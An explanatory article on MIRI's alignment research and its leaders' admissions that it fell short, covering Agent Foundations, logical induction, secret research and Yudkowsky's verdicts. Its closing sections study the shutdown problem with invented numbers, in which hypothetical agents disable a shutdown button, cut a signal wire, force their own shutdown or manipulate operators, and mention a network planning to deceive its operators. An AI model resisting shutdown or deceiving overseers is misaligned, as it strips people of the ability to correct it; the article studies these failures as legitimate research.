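# What MIRI's leaders said about the failure of their own alignment research

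## The two research programmes and what they were meant to achieve

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to its own strategy update (MIRI, 2024), the original aim was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Nate Soares, who was executive director by 2017, set the institute's strategy in the years most relevant here.

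Between 2020 and 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares said publicly that MIRI's alignment research had not produced enough. MIRI had two main research programmes, which later accounts often treat as one. Agent Foundations, the institute's focus from 2013, was mathematical, and MIRI published much of it. The 2017 research directions were a separate, engineering-heavy programme that MIRI kept mostly private. Soares was referring to this second programme when he wrote in December 2020 that an effort had "largely failed".

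### Agent Foundations

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) starts from three questions: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure that the agent will cooperate while programmers improve its design, since early designs will contain mistakes. MIRI calls this cooperation corrigibility. A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. MIRI's announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), lists a paper on corrigibility first among six supporting papers. MIRI adopted the title "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish this agenda from a new one on machine-learning systems, to which it planned to give about half of its research time (*New paper*, 2016). The 2017 programme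 is separate from both agendas.

The case for doing theory first rested on the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein recalled a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by variation and selection, was used to design an oscillator. The resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A search on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have found that solution. They argued that good behaviour in tests plus a gut feeling would not be enough for a system smarter than its makers, and that people would need to understand why the system ought to work.

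Soares and Fallenstein took chess as their model for that understanding. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, since no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed how a machine could, in principle, by searching a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, so Shannon's idealised solution is not a usable program, but without it one could hardly explain why a practical shortcut deserves trust. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do the same for general intelligence, and they expected the results to help whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or a hundred.

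Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, later regrouped the agenda's problems around the idea that an agent is part of the world it acts on. Standard theories of rational action treat the agent as if it stood outside its world. The paper's example of such an agent is Alexei, who is playing a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he presses buttons and sees pixels without ever having to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so no accurate model of it fits in her mind, and no clean boundary separates her from it. She has to reason about herself, and her own parts may have conflicting goals. Alexei's situation has a good theory, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, but Demski and Garrabrant had nothing comparable for Emmy's. AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity and picks the action with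 the highest expected reward. It is uncomputable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers.

An agent that reasons about itself can get even a trivial choice wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, a program must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It has access to its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it proves that the five brings more, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. Consider the statement S: "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing." If S had a proof, the program would find it and take the five. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second half, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true in logic. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the program can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem states that whenever one can prove that a proof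 of S would make S true, one can prove S: □(□S → S) → □S, where □ means "it is provable that". So S does have a proof, and a program that searches long enough finds it and takes the five dollars.

Demski and Garrabrant argued that if the basic concepts of agency fail as soon as the agent is part of its world, they are the wrong concepts, and developers who rely on them to build powerful systems will be in a bad position. They said they were not linking research problems directly to particular AI failures, and they did not expect real systems to fail by being "bad at counterfactuals". They also did not think ordinary AI research would fix the concepts along the way, since evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, without any understanding.

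### Deconfusion and the example of logical induction

In a 2018 research update written with help from several colleagues, Nate Soares called the goal of such work "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where one can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which even the best mathematicians of 1700 talked nonsense about. Students today can avoid this because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. By this standard, a theorem is a sign that somebody has become less confused, not a component for an AI system. Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using MIRI's theories and were not supposed to.

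MIRI's case for this standard relies most on a result called logical induction. It addresses a gap in probability theory, which handles uncertainty about the world but not uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, computation alone can settle whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before computing it. A real reasoner who hasn't computed the digit ought to give the claim a probability of about 10%, but the standard theory doesn't allow this.

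*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) handles uncertainty about mathematics by treating probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on a given day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction keeps proving theorems. Roughly, the reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trading strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount. This covers only strategies that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.

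The digits of π illustrate the criterion. Suppose the price of "the nth digit is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for ever larger n. A trader could sell a share for digit after digit, collecting 30 cents each time and paying out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average gain of 20 cents per share. The criterion forbids such unlimited profit, so the price cannot stay at 30 cents. Nor can it stay at 5 cents, because a trader could then profit by buying. As long as no efficient method predicts the digits, the prices have to settle near 10 cents. The same reasoning applies to logical relations. If two claims about a program's output exclude each other and both cost 90 cents, a trader can sell both and cannot lose. Once such cases form a pattern that an efficient trader can exploit, the prices have to reflect that pattern, often long before anyone could run the programs.

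Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm satisfies the criterion and that the criterion implies many desirable properties. The algorithm's probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and they track patterns of truth and falsehood faster than deduction can verify them. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without falling into the paradoxes of self-reference, which is the kind of ability Emmy needs. However, it uses its resources inefficiently and has no way to prioritise what to reason about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues called it a "partial solution" and "ultimately impractical".

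Soares agreed that it was "not a full answer" to how probabilistic reasoning about mathematics works. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how, even in principle, to assign sane probabilities to mathematical facts, and now somebody could. That is a real advance by the standard of deconfusion, but the standard gives little help in judging how large an advance it is towards alignment. Soares conceded that people had to recognise deconfusion mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that without the concept of deconfusion the institute's efforts "would strike me as mostly inane".

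MIRI did grade itself. Each year Soares, and later Garrabrant, scored the most important result in each area from 1 ("limited" progress) to 5 ("sizable"). MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the scores, leaving out research that the institute did not expect to make public soon:

| Area of Agent Foundations | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Forecast for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning under logical uncertainty, and learning about a world one is part of | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
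| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about agents smarter than oneself | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance (agents that do not deceive or resist their programmers) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Value specification (agents that learn what to value) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The theory of reasoning received the high marks, while the two areas closest to what most people would mean by alignment never scored above 2.

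### Why Yudkowsky and Soares changed course in 2017

In its 2014 agenda, MIRI considered it likely that smarter-than-human AI was decades away. By 2017 senior staff thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of thinking, might come sooner. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) MIRI listed some of the evidence. AI research was attracting more money and talent, leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI had made AGI their stated goal, and these groups were starting to look profitable. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had also gone within months from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the strongest. MIRI's staff were struck by how little new thinking this had taken, since scaling up existing techniques had met surprisingly few obstacles.

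Staff had become only "moderately" more inclined to expect AGI before 2035. They disagreed with one another, and their pooled estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built it by then. But even a moderate change counts against a research programme that might need decades to produce results.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI later said that Yudkowsky and Soares had come to doubt that anyone could solve Agent Foundations by 2035, stopped seeing it as the main way for things to go well, and spent their own time on other work. He said they still saw some value in the research, because AGI might be more than twenty years away and partial progress could help. Scott Garrabrant's team continued it throughout.

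MIRI's writing at the time fits Bensinger's explanation, but Soares's update adds a practical reason. Only a rare kind of mathematician had been able to speed up the older research. Good engineers from many backgrounds could work on the new ideas, and MIRI now had more money to hire them.

### The 2017 research directions

The new programme grew out of ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI never released the technical details, so this description relies on Soares's 2018 update, which gives only general themes. The most ambitious was a search for a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small adjustments that reduce a measured error. The researchers wanted to design an optimisation method from the lowest level up so that people could understand and align it. Soares did not claim that the alternative would be faster or cheaper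 than existing methods, but it had to be as broadly applicable. Another theme was to find parts of cognition that people could inspect and understand as cognition, without returning to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. The researchers also ran experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had previously put into a computer environment.

Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. The researchers often thought about the code in terms of type theory, which classifies expressions so that a computer can reject ill-formed combinations. This approach appealed to them because high-level abstractions would let them reason coherently about the systems they built. It also gave them unambiguous results, since they could tell whether the code passed the type checker and whether they had a proof.

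MIRI had just concluded that AGI was more likely to come soon and therefore more likely to resemble existing machine learning, yet its leaders responded by looking for a replacement for the core of machine learning. They chose this plan mainly because they thought something like it was necessary, and much less because they thought the field was heading that way. MIRI (2017) argued in a year-end appeal to donors that for AGI to turn out well, developers would need to know what problem each part of the system was solving, and that with most approaches they could not gain this understanding after the system was built without delays of several years. Soares likewise thought that even great progress in making current systems more robust would leave an AGI built on similar principles too opaque to align.

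In the same appeal, MIRI said it planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, and expected its budget to grow from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. In late 2018, it reported a net gain of two research staff.

### Keeping the results internal

In 2018 MIRI made its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares mainly worried that a theory of alignable optimisation might help people build AGI faster. He thought MIRI should share its insights as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and makes a calculation more trustworthy but no quicker. But publishing them could do harm if they were more like probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in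 a picture but was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which kind they were.

He admitted that this worry matters less if AGI is close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how people build it. That is awkward, since shorter timelines were part of the reason for the programme. He replied that staff disagreed about timelines, and that he would not commit MIRI to a course that was safe only if timelines were short.

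The other reasons concerned the pace of work. Researchers had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that half-formed ideas would help them much.

He also expected the policy's drawbacks "to be substantial". MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge recruits, would get less criticism from outside, would do less to speed up other people's research, and would give donors less information. Others might waste time rediscovering what it already knew. He still expected the policy to bring a net gain in speed. Because of the policy, anyone who wants to assess the programme now cannot examine its results, and the people who later judged it had also led it.

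### What they hoped for in 2018

When Fallenstein began the predecessor of this work, about three years before Soares's 2018 update, nobody at MIRI knew whether it would lead anywhere. In the update, Soares wrote that "None of us expect this research to die soon," and that some of the group hoped it might eventually lead to ways of tackling all the basic alignment problems. He meant the requirements for getting an AGI to carry out limited tasks safely, which is a smaller goal than aligning a fully autonomous AGI. He thought it "very possible" that MIRI could clear up enough confusion to pass on what it had learned before anyone built AGI. While working on the new directions, he had also come across a solution to the original version of an old Agent Foundations problem, about how an agent can trust the successors it builds, and he took such connections between the two programmes as a good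 sign.

Soares called the work "blue sky" research and guessed that most outsiders would find it of no practical interest. MIRI had also reminded its donors in 2017 that most things one tries in an experiment do not work. But Soares did not hedge the expectation that the research would last.

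## The December 2020 statement that the newer programme had "largely failed"

In December 2019, a year before the verdict, Soares still thought the 2017 programme was on a productive track. In a report to donors that month, MIRI (2019) quoted him as saying that progress had been slower than expected but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt less confused each week. He said that he and other researchers would spend hours on a problem, realise they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away with a clearer picture. For example, they might notice that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated.

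He was also disappointed, because he had expected exciting results sooner and had instead spent the time clearing up his own confusions and strengthening his frameworks. He pointed out that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, and he predicted results he would be more excited about "before too long". MIRI therefore planned to grow. Its research team was about to reach 20 people, and it wanted about ten more by the end of 2021. It expected to spend about $6.8 million in 2020, up from around $6 million in 2019.

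On 21 December 2020 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, reported a change of course in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). The update reported "limited progress" that year in the research that the leadership had been most excited about. It included a passage in which Soares wrote that the project "has, at this point, largely failed". MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) used milder terms, reporting "less concrete progress than we expected" and a decision to scale the work back.

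MIRI expected to have spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. Bourgon said it exceeded its $6.8 million estimate mostly because of moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. The $7.4 million covers the whole institute, not only the failed programme, although the 2017 directions had been MIRI's largest focus for several years.

### What "largely failed" meant

Soares explained that "failed" meant neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep focusing their main efforts on it. A project can fail in this sense and still have some chance of working. Bourgon wrote that many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory. They thought somebody might rescue the projects, perhaps by finding and correcting mistakes in how MIRI had approached the research. But attempting a rescue would have left less time to look for a better plan.

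Rob Bensinger, giving his own view with some input from colleagues, later said that MIRI judged research ideas against two thresholds. If an idea had even a "tiny scrap of hope" and lacked funding, MIRI would make sure it was funded, at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea had significant hope, MIRI would put everything it had into it. MIRI had done that with the 2017 directions, but by late 2020 it had concluded that they were moving too slowly to meet the higher threshold. Bensinger thought they might still meet the lower one.

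Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the domain was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. If the problem was bad execution, a better-run team might succeed with the same theory. If the domain is simply hard, that team would probably be slow too, and if the theory is wrong, better management would not help. Soares still had some hope in the theory, so he presumably did not think it had been refuted, but he did not say which explanation he found most likely.

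Some of the staff on the programme left MIRI because its new direction did not suit their skills. Others stayed to try to rescue the programme or moved to different experiments. An analyst who reviews AI safety organisations for donors wrote a year later that most of the engineering staff had left.

MIRI had no replacement ready. Bourgon said it might support a wider range of approaches, commit to an entirely new one if it found one with a real chance of success, or carry ideas from the 2017 work into later plans. He said MIRI would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid. It could afford to wait because it had received $4.38 million that year from the foundation Open Philanthropy alone.

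After the setback, the leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals, including those from other groups, for technical reasons that Yudkowsky set out over the next two years. They expected that their next directions would not resemble the popular ones.

### Which research the verdict covered

Some readers took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to Agent Foundations. In an online discussion, one of them cited Bourgon's talk of regrouping and possibly committing to "an entirely new approach" as a sign that most of MIRI's effort would now go into something unlike its work before 2017. Bensinger replied that MIRI was still pursuing Agent Foundations and the related problems of embedded agency, and was scaling back only the 2017 directions.

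The update supports Bensinger. Soares's passage describes an attempt to build practical foundations for alignable AI without relying on gradient descent, which fits only the 2017 programme. Elsewhere in the update, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe agents in a way that makes the line between agent and environment depend on how one divides up a situation. The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, about reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment. Emmy, the agent who is smaller than her world, faces both problems.

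The reader then explained that he had meant "agent foundations" broadly, as any research that seeks a foundational understanding of agency. He had a point in that sense. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) had called the new work "quite contiguous" with Agent Foundations and said that people not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either. Both programmes aimed at deconfusion, so the 2020 disappointment may be some evidence about how quickly this style of research can produce results. It is weak evidence, because the newer programme also had to replace gradient descent, which Agent Foundations never attempted.

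The statement's narrow scope does not mean that MIRI's leaders endorsed the older programme. Yudkowsky and Soares had already stopped treating Agent Foundations as the main hope in 2017, and the update did not reverse that.

### The deadline argument

Soares said slow progress was part of the reason for losing hope. He wrote that the field of alignment "is working under a deadline", and that a group whose work is going slowly enough does better to give up and turn to projects with a real chance of putting the first AGI systems on alignable foundations.

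The argument assumes that alignment research must be ready by the time developers build the first AGI. A programme's chance of mattering is then the chance that its approach works, multiplied by the chance that, if it works, the researchers finish in time. Slow progress lowers the chance of finishing in time, even if the theory still looks as good. Researchers can't spend the same hours on two programmes, so they should compare their programme's chance of mattering with that of the best alternative.

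The numbers in this table are invented. A team is choosing between an established programme that it thinks has a 50% chance of being right but needs 20 more years, and a new idea that has a 10% chance and would take 8 years.

| | Chance the approach works | Years needed | Chance that AGI takes longer than that | Chance of success in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI probably soon** | | | | |
| Established programme | 50% | 20 | 10% | 5% |
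| New idea | 10% | 8 | 70% | 7% |
| **AGI probably later** | | | | |
| Established programme | 50% | 20 | 60% | 30% |
| New idea | 10% | 8 | 90% | 9% |

If AGI is probably coming soon, the team should abandon a theory it considers five times as likely to be right as the alternative, but it should keep working on the theory if AGI will probably take longer. Its opinion of the theory is the same in both cases, so a decision to stop does not show that the theory is wrong.

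Given the same numbers, some staff might reasonably have tried to save the established programme. Suppose the team discovered that bad working methods were causing the delay, and that better ones would cut the remaining time from 20 years to 8. The programme would then have a 35% chance of succeeding in time, even with AGI probably coming soon, compared with 7% for the new idea.

MIRI's decision was harder than the one in the table because MIRI had no specific alternative to compare. It was betting that a search would find something better, while believing that most existing proposals were poor. That can still be the right choice if the current programme's chances are low enough, but it depends on how likely the search is to succeed. The update gives no probabilities for this and no dates for AGI, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation.

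MIRI also had to estimate how long the rest of the work would take, which is difficult if research progresses as Soares described. In the 2019 report he had said that long gaps between results were common, and that one should sometimes expect "cascades of surprisingly rapid progress". If so, a slow year is weak evidence of when the work will finish. By the end of 2020 the leaders had seen about four years of the new programme, which is better evidence but still leaves room for disagreement. Somebody who expected AGI later than Soares did could accept his whole argument and still think that MIRI stopped too early.

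Slow progress was an especially serious problem for this programme, since MIRI had begun it partly because it thought AGI might come sooner than expected. Agent Foundations had become more of a bet on AGI being far off, which may be why MIRI did not end that work for the same reason in 2020. MIRI applied the argument to Agent Foundations in 2024.

### What outsiders can learn from unpublished research

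MIRI has not published the technical work, and no detailed post-mortem by Soares, Yudkowsky or former staff appears to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the programme failed because of bad execution, a hard domain or a flawed theory. They would need to know at least which problems the researchers attempted and where they got stuck.

MIRI had counted on new engineers to speed the work up. It added eight research staff in the two years to December 2019, but a year later its leaders still considered progress too slow. A simple shortage of people is therefore a less likely explanation for the slow progress, though not all the new staff worked on the programme. Evan Hubinger, for instance, was pursuing his own agenda on a different approach to alignment.

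Soares had also suspected that the work was partly serial, meaning that researchers had to clear up some confusions before they could clear up others. Adding people does little to speed up steps that must happen in order. This would fit the explanation that the domain is hard, but a badly run project could look the same from outside.

Outsiders can learn more from the verdict about how well MIRI could judge its own progress. In 2018 Soares had said that many at the institute had long-term models of which short-term feats indicate progress. In 2019 he expected better results fairly soon, mainly because he and his colleagues felt less confused each week. A year later he had lost hope in the project as a main focus. The researchers may have been gaining real understanding too slowly for it to matter, or their feeling of clarity may have been a poor guide. Either way, a report of growing clarity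 is weak evidence that results will come soon, particularly when there is no published theorem to examine.

Well before MIRI's December 2020 statement, critics had raised the problem of how to judge secret research. When MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to worries about publishing potentially dangerous work. An analyst who reviewed AI safety groups for donors objected that a group might publish nothing because it had nothing publishable, or because its members enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. Talented people have spent years in isolation on pointless work. But refusing to fund secret research would pressure groups to reveal dangerous ideas for money, and the analyst found no good solution. After the 2020 statement, the same analyst wrote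 that it hardly changed their opinion of MIRI, since they had never given the secret programme much credit.

The policy may also have cost MIRI money. Its fundraiser at the end of 2019 brought in $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, down from $947,000 the year before. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), several donors said they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. MIRI also listed other possible causes, including lower cryptocurrency prices and the lack of a very large donation, and did not know how much each cause had contributed.

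MIRI had answered much of this criticism in advance. Soares had accepted that the policy would make things difficult for donors, partly because funding was less of a constraint than before. He compared MIRI's research to the notes of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations about electromagnetism that he could not turn into a formal theory. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for Maxwell's equations, and Soares thought outsiders could likewise wait until MIRI's ideas were clearer.

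One of MIRI's supporters added that MIRI had lost little scrutiny, because few outsiders had engaged with its research even when it published openly. Those who did mostly said they could not see why the research would work.

Soares's comparison assumes that someone like Maxwell eventually comes along. MIRI's leaders moved their main efforts away from the 2017 programme before anyone had published a theory from it, so people who waited learned only that it had largely failed. The worry about helping others build AGI could still justify keeping the details private, but it is a weaker reason for saying nothing about what went wrong, since MIRI could probably describe mistakes in how it ran the project without revealing the theory.

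Outside criticism might also have helped the researchers. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a former researcher on a different, later MIRI project recalled someone pointing out problems with the team's work, mainly that its ideas did not differ enough from those of other computer scientists to offer many easy discoveries. He would have left earlier if he had heard this earlier. He suggested that such a team could limit the danger by working in public until it began to get impressive results, then going private. If the 2017 programme had done this, outsiders would have had a record of the work to examine.

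## Yudkowsky's verdicts of 2021 and 2022

Soares's verdict of December 2020 covered one programme. Over the next eighteen months Yudkowsky judged the whole field of alignment, including MIRI's work, and said he no longer knew what to try.

### The chat of September 2021

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky held an online chat with invited participants, nearly all of them anonymous, and MIRI published it that November. One participant asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he could. He first answered "I don't know." He said the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He asked what other people were supposed to do about alignment research when he himself was "not sure what to try there". He had "a few stupid ideas" in machine learning, but they needed a sizeable closed project full of people he could trust not to publish, and he knew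 of no such project.

Yudkowsky thought almost everybody in the field was avoiding the hard problems. People chose projects they knew would end in a publishable paper, which in his view ruled out real research from the start. He made a few exceptions. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, was at least trying to have foundational ideas, though "they're all wrong". Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get "far too little done far too late".

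Yudkowsky judged MIRI almost as harshly. He said people who had worked there had come up with "some actually-useful notions here and there", such as Jessica Taylor's quantilisation. A quantiliser picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of ordinary actions, because the single best action may be something extreme that nobody foresaw. He also praised Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher whom MIRI helped to fund, for work on the shutdown problem. He did not mention logical induction, MIRI's chief example of success a few years earlier, but the omission proves little because he was only giving examples.

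One blogger wrote in a point-by-point summary of the chat that "Agent Foundations is a failure". The blogger marked this as an inference, and Yudkowsky did not use those words. It seems to come from Yudkowsky's exchange with Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who had argued in 2008 that most goals give an AI a reason to protect itself.

Omohundro was much more hopeful, because he trusted mathematical proof. He wanted developers to run AI software only if it came with a proof that it would stay within safe limits. Checking proofs takes little computing power. For example, a 500-line program can quickly verify all 38,000 theorems in one library of formal mathematics. He expected AI systems to become good at finding proofs too, and he thought that useful tasks such as designing proteins did not require unsafe behaviour.

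Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be. A neural network multiplies and adds enormous arrays of numbers, and one can prove that the rounding errors stay below some bound. But "it wasn't floating-point error that was going to kill you," he wrote. The theorem would also hold for a network that is planning to deceive its operators, because that network can do its arithmetic just as accurately.

Omohundro replied with the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. Proving that it never will requires formal descriptions of the robot's position, the boundary of the premises, the hardware and the program, and engineers already write rougher versions of these. Yudkowsky answered that a proof covers only the description. If a machine has learned its picture of the world from data, he said, nobody has labelled the picture's parts, and it will not match reality exactly. AI systems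 have since become far better at finding proofs, as Omohundro expected, but Yudkowsky's objection was about what to prove.

None of this is a verdict on Agent Foundations. MIRI had valued theorems as a sign of clearer concepts, not as guarantees of safety, and Soares wrote in 2022 that trying to get provable guarantees about AGI was "silly".

Some people objected to Yudkowsky's judgement of the field. During the chat, a participant said that big problems are solved by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that they probably disagreed about how much time was left and how hard alignment was, not about what small steps can achieve over decades. After publication, an alignment researcher complained that MIRI's leaders had found they were making no progress and then declared everyone else's work worthless instead of switching to something else. The researcher later apologised for the tone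 but stood by some of the concerns. Another commenter answered that the people who understand a problem best may well be the most pessimistic about it, and that somebody trying to build a bridge to the Moon can make real progress in metallurgy and still have no chance.

### AGI Ruin

In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted AGI Ruin, a list of 43 reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. He called it a "poorly organized list of individual rants". Most of the points are about AI, but several concern what MIRI had tried.

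In the preamble, Yudkowsky denied that alignment is impossible. He would expect people to succeed if they had a century and unlimited retries. He thought they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice. He compared the problem to the early decades of neural networks, when most researchers used the sigmoid, a complicated function that passes training signals badly through many layers. Much later they found that max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, works far better. He wrote that people would have to make do with alignment's equivalent of sigmoids on the first attempt that could kill them.

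Yudkowsky's standard of success was low. He would accept an AGI that carried out one task big enough to protect the world, with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He was now extending the deadline argument, which Soares had applied to one programme, to everybody.

Point 24 divides attempts at alignment into two kinds. In the first, developers build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want after careful reflection, and let it act without supervision. Yudkowsky considered human values far too complicated to get right on the first try. In the second, they build a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all of our values but lets people correct it. He thought this somewhat less hopeless but still unworkable, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay running: "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". He compared training it to accept shutdown to teaching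 a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer on the training examples, but the answer conflicts with everything else it has learned. He warned that people who confuse the two approaches may not notice that each has its own obstacle.

In point 23, Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had "tried and failed to find a coherent formula" for an agent that would accept shutdown without actively trying to cause it.

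### The shutdown problem

The attempt goes back to *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that MIRI listed first in support of its 2014 agenda. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Armstrong, considered an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The researchers wanted a utility function under which the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, neither prevents nor causes the press, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal job.

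Some invented numbers show why this is difficult. Suppose that normal running is worth 10 to the agent and that the programmers will press the button with a probability of one half. The agent can pay 1 to disable the button or pay 1 to make sure that somebody presses it. Its choice depends on how much utility the designers attach to shutdown:

| Value of shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Cause a press |
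|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **5.5** | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | **15** | 9 | 19 |

The bold figures are for the behaviour the designers want. If shutdown is worth 1, the agent disables the button, since 9 is more than 5.5. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent gets itself shut down. If it could not reach the button, it might do something harmful to frighten its programmers into pressing it.

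With these numbers, any value between 8 and 12 makes the agent leave the button alone, because it would lose more by interfering than it would gain. But Soares and colleagues pointed out that the safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by interfering, until the only safe value is exactly that of normal running. That value also changes, so an agent that starts out indifferent has a new reason to avoid shutdown if it then wins the lottery.

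Armstrong's idea, called utility indifference, was to recalculate the balance for every action. The designers add a correction to the utility of shutdown:

correction = (expected utility if nobody presses the button) − (expected utility of shutdown if somebody does)

Each term depends on the action the agent is considering. If shutdown is worth 1, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9, so both branches are worth 10. The agent no longer gains anything by fighting the button or pressing it.

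The agent also loses any incentive to keep the shutdown button working. Suppose a wire carries the shutdown signal to some heavy machinery, and cutting it would make normal running slightly more efficient, worth 10.1 instead of 10. Pressing the button after that would leave the machinery running out of control, which the original shutdown function scores at −1,000. The correction rises to 10.1 + 1,000 = 1,010.1, so the branch with the press is also worth 10.1. The agent therefore cuts the wire for a gain of 0.1. Soares and colleagues proved that in their model the agent would cut the wire however small the gain and however great the harm.

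They also found that the corrected agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. In their example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the unpressed case is worth 10, and the correction raises the value of the pressed case to match. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though being switched off after tails could prevent the coin from landing tails.

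Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical actions might fix the coin case. The wire case looked harder to fix, because the compensation that makes the agent ignore the wire is central to the method. They had no solution. They were using the problem as a small model of corrigibility in general and did not expect to attach such buttons to real machines.

### Other attempts at the problem

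Another approach is to make the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a shutdown command as information. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that this depends on the programmers having described the possible goals correctly, because an error can remove the incentive to obey. In an earlier, crude example from Soares and colleagues, a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study which drugs produce the most of it, and resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

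*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal, the case that Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid. If such an AI escaped its operators' control and reached its own off-button, it would press it rather than harm anyone. The shutdown would also warn people that the AI had acquired dangerous abilities. The paper accepts that the AI would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down, but argues that this problem is not so serious.

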